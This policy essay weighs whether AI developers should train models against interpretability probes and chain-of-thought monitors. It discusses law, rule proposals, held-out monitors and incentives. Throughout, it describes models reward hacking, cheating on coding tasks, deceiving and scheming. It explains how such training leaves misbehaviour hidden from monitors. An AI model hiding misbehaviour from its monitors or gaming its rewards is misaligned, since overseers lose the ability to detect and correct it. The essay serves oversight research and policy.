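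The fall could mean less misbehaviour or a less effective monitor, as with OpenAI's count of flagged coding tasks. Ignoring false alarms, say the probe caught 80 percent of deceptive answers before the training, so the model was deceptive in 10 percent of its answers. If the probe still catches 80 percent, the training has cut deception to 0.25 percent of answers. If the probe now catches only 2 percent, the model is still deceptive in 10 percent of its answers. The probe would flag 0.2 percent of answers in both cases.

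**Under the European Code**, the omission would probably be a breach. The probe is both a safety mitigation and an evaluation, and the developer has to describe both to the AI Office, including the mitigation's limitations. The developer must also test whether its mitigations work as planned, and it can't do that convincingly with the probe it trained on. The Code requires scientific rigour in evaluations, and one way to show it is to keep test data out of training. The developer could point out that a probe is an instrument, not test data, but signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, and the reason for keeping test data out of training applies equally to the probe.

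A developer that hadn't signed would still have to record the training method in its technical documentation, but the AI Office would see that record only if it asked for it.

**In California**, the legal issue is whether the report was misleading. The law covers statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines to include a model evading its developer's control in a way that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It probably covers a claim that the model is safe because the probe finds no deceptive plans, but it might not cover a general claim that a chatbot seldom lies.

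The good-faith exception would then matter. A developer could easily defend the figure if it had tested the model with held-out probes and found that the original probe still worked, but it would have almost no defence if it had seen the probe fail and published the figure anyway. The case is harder if the developer never checked. It could say that it believed the figure, but the belief would also have to be reasonable, and a frontier developer would struggle to argue that it had never heard of the problem after OpenAI published its results on obfuscation in March 2025. Even so, the rule gives developers some reason not to test, since a bad result would be the best evidence against them.

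**In Illinois**, the audit might make matters worse. Suppose the developer's framework promises to "use interpretability tools to assess deception", and the developer does so. The auditor could then report that the developer had followed its framework, and readers might take this as support for a figure that the auditor never tested. A better framework would promise to assess deception with tools that had no influence on training, which an auditor could check against the company's code and records.

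An outside evaluator who had only the model's weights would find it difficult to prove that the developer had trained on the probe. The evaluator could collect answers known to be deceptive and test both the original probe and a newly fitted one on them. If the old probe caught 2 percent and the new one caught 75 percent, the model would still represent deception in a form that probes can detect, but that form would have changed since the old probe was fitted. The evaluator would then have good reason to distrust the published figure, but not proof of training on the probe, since ordinary fine-tuning can also shift a model's representations. If the new probe failed too, the evaluator would know even less about the cause.

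The Commission could more easily ask a developer directly which monitors influenced a model's training, by any route, and which were held out. Under the AI Act, a false or incomplete answer to a formal request can lead to a fine of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. The threat of a fine would deter deliberate concealment, but a developer can also be wrong about its own training, as Anthropic and OpenAI both were about the chain of thought. The Commission would therefore also need to ask how the developer had checked its answer.

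## Who should decide, and which rules have been proposed

No law governs whether a frontier developer may use a probe's output in the training reward, so each company currently decides for itself. Researchers and commentators have proposed several alternatives.

| Rule | Who supports it | Evidence it needs | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Mowshowitz. Wentworth would also stop training on judged outputs | Such training usually damages monitors, and developers can correct the same faults in other ways | Inspect the code that calculates losses and rewards |
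| Free research, with limits on frontier use | Nanda defends the research. McGrath opposes frontier use for now | Results from small models help predict what happens in large ones | The same inspection, but only at frontier developers |
| Permission on conditions | Arike and RohanS | A held-out monitor still detects misbehaviour after training | Test the model with tools the developer has never had |
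| Disclosure alone | Nobody named here argues for only this, but most proposals include some of it | Readers can understand the disclosure and act on it | Compare the disclosure with training records |
| Developer discretion | This is current practice for activations | Developers lose enough from a broken monitor to protect it themselves | There is nothing to check |

A ban that covered research would be nearly impossible to enforce, because anyone who can fine-tune an openly available model can run these experiments. Only a few companies train frontier models, so inspectors could realistically examine that training, but they would need to see the training code or records.

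### What researchers asked of developers in 2025

Researchers at the leading companies have come closest to a common position on the chain of thought. In July 2025, about 40 people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, writing for themselves rather than their employers. They asked frontier developers to create good tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model.

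The researchers suggested that if monitorability fell during training, a developer might go back to an earlier saved version of the model. A developer that adopted a design without readable reasoning might explain the decision in the system card. They didn't ask for a ban on training the chain of thought. If training on the reasoning made a model much better aligned and only slightly less monitorable, they said, a developer might decide it was worthwhile. They warned that firm commitments to preserve the chain of thought in its present form could rule out better safety methods.

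Their requests therefore combine disclosure with developer discretion. Tomek Korbak, one of the lead authors, gave the reasoning in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by FAR.AI. He said most policies on the subject involve complex trade-offs, but measuring monitorability and using the measurements in decisions seem to have no significant downside. That is true while the measurements only inform a decision. A company that needs a good score to release a model also has a reason to train for the score.

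The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, went slightly further in a January 2026 issue brief also called *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It recommended that, "all else equal", developers avoid training the chain of thought to "look nice" and instead train it only to produce better outputs and actions. But the Forum also said that other considerations might override its recommendations, and it described no way to enforce them. A developer could train on a chain-of-thought monitor for safety reasons and plausibly claim to have followed the brief.

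Neither document says developers should keep interpretability tools out of training, although both groups hope that interpretability will eventually become a reliable way to oversee models. Until interpretability offers insight similar to that from written reasoning, the Forum wants developers to prefer designs that have to reason in text. If written reasoning becomes less informative, as it did with GPT-6 Astra, developers will depend more on interpretability tools.

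The researchers' argument seems to apply to those tools too. They say unscored reasoning can reveal misbehaviour because reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, so it treats the reasoning much as it treats activations. Activations keep this advantage only while developers don't score them either.

Measuring monitorability is already practical. OpenAI built 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a method that needs fewer resources, in which any capable language model follows a standard prompt to rate the reasoning for legibility and coverage. Legibility is roughly whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is roughly whether it includes the steps needed to reach the answer.

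Outsiders could use the cheaper method only if they could see the reasoning, which OpenAI withholds from users. The Forum declined to recommend publishing it because public scrutiny would give companies a reason to sanitise it. The 2025 researchers took no position, partly for the same reason. A developer could avoid this problem by publishing a list of the monitors that influenced training, which would contain none of the model's reasoning.

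### Training with some tools and testing with others

Most proposals to allow training on interpretability signals under certain conditions require a developer to keep some monitors out of training. In Goodfire's essay on intentional design, McGrath argues that this division follows naturally from how much computation the tools need. A tool that runs throughout training has to be fast and use little compute, while a developer needs to examine a finished model thoroughly only once. He suggests using sparse autoencoders and similar tools in training, and reserving activation oracles and AI agents that spend a long time investigating a model for testing.

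McGrath also says the main weakness of this plan is that the most successful interpretability tools so far rely on the same assumption about how models represent information. If training moves misbehaviour into a form that doesn't fit the assumption, all of those tools could miss it. He is more optimistic about activation oracles because they can express more complicated relationships, but he says all such solutions are still hypothetical.

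How well a training tool and a testing tool work together depends partly on whether they miss the same cases. Suppose a developer has 1,000 known cases of cheating, and each tool misses 100 of them. If the tools fail independently, the testing tool should miss only about 10 of the 100 cases that the training tool missed. If they share an assumption, it might miss 80 of them.

In both situations, the developer could truthfully report that each tool catches 90 percent of cheating. But once the developer trains on the first tool, most of the remaining cheating will be the kind that tool misses. The second tool would catch about 90 percent of it in the first situation and 20 percent in the second. A rule should therefore require developers to report how well the testing tool works on cases that the training tool misses. Even this figure may be too optimistic, since training can produce kinds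 of cheating that weren't among the original 1,000 cases.

In April 2026, RohanS argued in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* that developers should probably train on more signals while reserving others for evaluation. Each monitor rules out some misbehaviour, and if the monitors are varied enough, behaving well might be easier for a model than evading all of them. RohanS suggests combining monitors that read activations, reasoning and outputs, and building them on different models. Ideally, if a trick fooled one monitor, another used in training would catch it, as would several held out for evaluation.

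RohanS calls this a weak guess. The best evidence for it is a short Anthropic experiment in which a model failed to learn to beat two monitors at once. He also thinks it's plausible that, with enough variety, developers could train on every detector they have. They would then have no independent way to check whether the variety was enough.

When a detector finds misbehaviour, RohanS suggests that developers ask a language model to describe it in both specific and general terms, draw a principle from the description, and train the original model to follow that principle instead of penalising it. He expects this to cause less obfuscation than a penalty. It might, because the model would learn from examples of good behaviour rather than from the detector's score, but he cites no direct comparison.

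He is also more willing to train away careless work and reward hacking than to train away scheming, and thinks a developer that catches a model scheming should probably not deploy it. A conditional rule could make the same distinction. It would then matter less that nobody knows how to test whether training has removed a hidden goal.

RohanS cites a framework by Kaufmann and colleagues that could make the conditions more precise. They divide the reward into a part that depends on the model's output and a part that depends on its chain of thought, and classify the two parts before training as aligned, orthogonal or in conflict. They predicted that conflicting rewards would reduce monitorability, orthogonal ones would leave it unchanged and aligned ones would improve it. In their experiments, conflicting rewards did reduce monitorability.

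In OpenAI's coding experiment, for example, the rewards conflicted because the tests rewarded cheating while the monitor penalised reasoning that revealed it. A reward for clearly written reasoning might be orthogonal to the task. A rule based on this framework could forbid training with conflicting rewards and allow training with orthogonal ones. However, Kaufmann and colleagues studied the chain of thought, so somebody would have to test whether their classification also predicts what happens to activations.

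### Keeping the version from before the training

The proposal to train on interpretability readings only once, at the end of training, would also require developers to evaluate the version from before that step and make it as widely available as the new one. Outsiders could then run the same monitors on both versions. If a probe's readings fell sharply between the two but an independent count of misbehaviour did not, they would have good evidence that the final step had made the probe less reliable.

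Releasing the earlier version publicly may be a bad idea if it is more dangerous. The developer could instead give evaluators access under the security arrangements it uses for other unreleased models.

A related proposal is to deploy both versions, since the trained one may misbehave less while the untrained one remains easier to monitor. Suppose each version misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks, and the monitor catches 80 percent of misbehaviour by the untrained version but only 2 percent by the trained one. If the developer splits 10,000 tasks equally between them, it should expect about five cases from each version and catch about four of the ten. If it gives all the tasks to the trained version, it should still expect about ten cases but will probably catch none.

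In this example, training only damaged the monitor. If it had also improved the model's behaviour, the developer would be accepting more misbehaviour from the untrained version in return for a better chance of discovering a fault. That is worthwhile only if the developer withdraws both versions when the untrained one shows a serious fault, since the trained one might have the same fault in a less visible form. A company that earns most of its revenue from the trained version would have a strong reason to claim that the fault was specific to the untrained one.

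The essay *Should you train against the monitor?* supports mixed deployment. Its author sees about a 35 percent chance that a developer who could deploy only one model should train it on the monitor, but calls this "not a robust opinion at all". Whether to do so depends on how much safety comes from the model's good intentions and how much from the developer's ability to monitor it. The author expects developers to rely more on good intentions as they hand over more work to AI, and thinks they should then gradually begin training on the monitor.

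This timing is a problem because a developer about to trust a model with important decisions needs especially good evidence that the model's intentions are good, and the monitor may be one of the few sources of it. Training on the monitor would be easier to justify if the developer had first used it to decide whether to hand over those decisions.

### Who has to prove what

If nobody knows whether a training method damages monitors, whether developers use it depends on who has to provide the evidence. Bronson Schoen, who argued for keeping a detector out of training in the discussion under *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, expects that developers will assume a useful method is harmless until somebody shows otherwise. He points out that Anthropic at first trained on the chain of thought, and that OpenAI had to write a paper to argue that doing so causes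 obfuscation.

Schoen is particularly worried about a case where penalising a detector's reading appears to fix reward hacking, but the company has no held-out detector it trusts. He thinks the company would use the method by default, which he calls an "inverted burden of proof". He wants the developer to show that a held-out monitor still works.

Nanda replied that demonstrating obfuscation would be easy enough that he would probably give the project to a junior researcher. But he doesn't think that would justify avoiding a method unless critics also showed either that the method fails to improve behaviour or that the tool it damages is important. He says that case was easier to make for the chain of thought, which people can read and is clearly useful.

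OpenAI monitors training runs with probes, and Anthropic has used activation readings in a pre-release audit. Critics can therefore show the importance of the damaged tool more easily than they could when Nanda wrote this in early 2026.

Nanda and Schoen are also partly discussing different decisions. Nanda fears that untested assumptions will make the research taboo, which would stop people from collecting the evidence that either side needs. Schoen describes what companies will do with a method once it exists. A rule could allow the research and still require developers to provide that evidence before using a method on frontier models.

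Dividing the burden this way has a practical reason. Outside researchers can show obfuscation in a small model, but a developer can answer that its own model, probe or training method is different. Only the developer, or someone it gives access, can run the experiment that would settle the question. If critics had to prove harm in frontier models, a developer could win the argument by refusing them access.

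A developer would also need a clear standard to meet. Suppose it has to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a held-out monitor misses no more than 5 percent of misbehaviour. If the monitor catches every case in a random sample, the smallest sample that is large enough satisfies

$$0.95^n \le 0.05$$

which gives $n = 59$. To show that the monitor misses no more than 1 percent, the developer would need 299 cases without a miss.

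These must be cases where the trained model misbehaved and someone identified the misbehaviour without using the monitor. They become harder to find as training improves the model's behaviour. If the trained model deceives people in 0.25 percent of its answers, the developer would have to examine about 24,000 answers to find 59 deceptive ones. The developer could instead plant faults in copies of the model, as in the auditing games that McGrath proposed, but a monitor that detects planted faults may still miss those that arise naturally.

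With enough work, a developer could meet this standard for false claims or cheating on coding tasks, but not for hidden goals, because nobody can yet check those independently. A rule that put the burden on developers would allow some training on false claims but, for now, effectively ban training against a probe for scheming.

### What counts as training on a reading

Developers need to know which practices a rule covers, unless it gives them complete discretion. This can be hard to determine, as with reward models that use a linear scorer on the last layer. One commenter on Nanda's post says that such a reward model is "basically just a probe" and that its use doesn't seem to have done anything really bad to interpretability.

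That is only limited reassurance, because the two scorers are nearly identical but read different activations. A reward model is normally a separate network, so its scorer reads that network's own activations as it processes the answer, and the model being trained receives only the score. A probe on the model being trained reads activations that training can change directly.

A rule could therefore cover only readings taken from the model in training. This would exempt ordinary reward models, and also Goodfire's work on false claims, because the reward probes there read a frozen copy of the original model. The exemption for Goodfire's method makes sense if the aim is to protect the trained model's activations from direct pressure, but less so if auditors plan to run the same probes on the same frozen copy, since the trained model may have learned to write text that the probes misclassify.

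A rule that covered only probe scores would also miss methods such as preventative steering and concept ablation, which don't reward the model for a low score but may still make existing probes less reliable.

People can also bring a monitor's signal into training, for instance by removing tasks on which a probe detected the model cheating. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* treats such changes as separate from training on the monitor and says developers should ideally make them first. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 cross-company paper, instead lists using a monitor to help fix training tasks as a form of indirect pressure.

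A plan on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog would make this route part of normal development. Auditors would look for signs of misalignment, using interpretability among other methods. If they found any, the developer would try to identify the cause, return to an earlier point in fine-tuning and try again until the model appeared well aligned. If attempts kept failing in consistent ways, the developer would change its approach.

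A broad ban would forbid this plan, although many people would consider it responsible. Yet the plan does put pressure on the audit. Suppose every attempt produces a misaligned model, and the audit independently catches each with a probability of 80 percent. The chance that at least one passes within five attempts is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

The developer should therefore say how many earlier versions failed and what it changed after each failure.

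RohanS observes in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* that whether a developer has used a signal in training is a matter of degree, because an evaluation tool may share more or fewer failures with the tools used in training. This is a bigger problem for a ban, which has to draw a line, than for disclosure. A developer could report each monitor that affected training, which network it read, whether its results entered the loss, the reward or a person's decision, and how often that happened. Readers could then judge how independent each monitor still was.

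### Why a developer might break a shared norm

Even developers that agree on a rule may have reasons to break it. Suppose two companies promise not to train on their monitors. A company that secretly breaks the promise gains 3 units from a cheaper or better-behaved model, but each company loses 2 units for every breach, because a breach makes a serious accident more likely. The first company's results would be as follows.

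| | The rival keeps the promise | The rival breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps the promise | 0 | −2 |
| The company breaks it | 1 | −1 |

Whatever the rival does, the company is 1 unit better off breaking the promise than keeping it. The same is true for the rival, so both may break it and end up with −1 each, when both would have had 0 by keeping it.

Inspections could change this. If inspectors discover a breach with probability $p$ and the penalty is $F$, the company does better by keeping its promise when $pF > 1$. With a 5 percent chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed 20 units, almost seven times what the company gained from the training. With a 50 percent chance, a penalty of just over 2 units would be enough. Giving inspectors better access to training records makes discovery more likely, so it can deter a breach as well as a very large fine can.

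The example assumes that a company suffers no further loss when it damages its own monitor. OpenAI would lose more, since it depends on probes to notice dangerous behaviour during training. If OpenAI itself lost more than 1 additional unit, it would do better to keep the promise. But the people who benefit from the training may not rely on the monitor. A team under pressure to reduce reward hacking could meet its target by training with a probe penalty, and the security team might not discover until much later that its alerts had become less reliable.

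Companies also break such norms by accident, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did when they exposed chains of thought to graders. A rival couldn't have distinguished those mistakes from deliberate breaches. A company that suspects others of cheating has less reason to keep its own promise, so routine checks would help even if every company meant to comply.

### Developers, industry bodies, auditors and regulators

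Developers know the most about their training and can compare a model before and after a change. But they also benefit directly from a better model and reassuring safety results, and they have sometimes been wrong about what influenced the reward. They are well placed to propose and test training methods, but not to be the only judges of whether the tests were good enough.

An industry body can draw on several companies' experience and revise a norm quickly. But the norm would restrain its own members, which may help explain why the Frontier Model Forum qualified the recommendations in its issue brief so heavily. An industry body would be a particularly poor choice to hold held-out monitors, because its members are the companies that shouldn't have them. It could usefully agree on a common format for reporting which monitors affected training.

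Independent auditors could keep tools that no developer has seen. They would need interpretability experts, enough time and access to activations, and a developer can often decide who gets these. An auditor that depends on a company for future work may hesitate to publish a bad result. Without training records or known cases of misbehaviour to test its tools on, even an independent auditor would struggle to interpret a clean result.

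Regulators can demand records and punish false answers, so they don't depend on a company's goodwill, but they lack technical knowledge. A law banning particular kinds of probe could easily forbid ordinary reward models and fail to cover a method invented the following year. A better law would require developers to disclose every monitor that influenced training and to keep some effective test out of training, because those duties would still make sense if the tools changed.

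Regulators also need to see evidence of misbehaviour before they can judge how serious it is. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* suggests that a developer might keep models whose scheming it can detect, partly to demonstrate the risk and help countries coordinate. A developer that trained this behaviour away and deleted the earlier versions would have less evidence to show a sceptical government. It might prefer not to have that evidence, since showing it could lead to stricter rules.

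These strengths suggest dividing the decision. A developer could choose the training method, an evaluator with private tools could test the result, and a regulator could require both the test and the disclosure. The developer should name its held-out monitors before training begins. Otherwise it could run several afterwards and report only the most reassuring result as the independent test. Companies that follow the European Code could name these monitors in the outline of planned techniques that they must already send to the AI Office.
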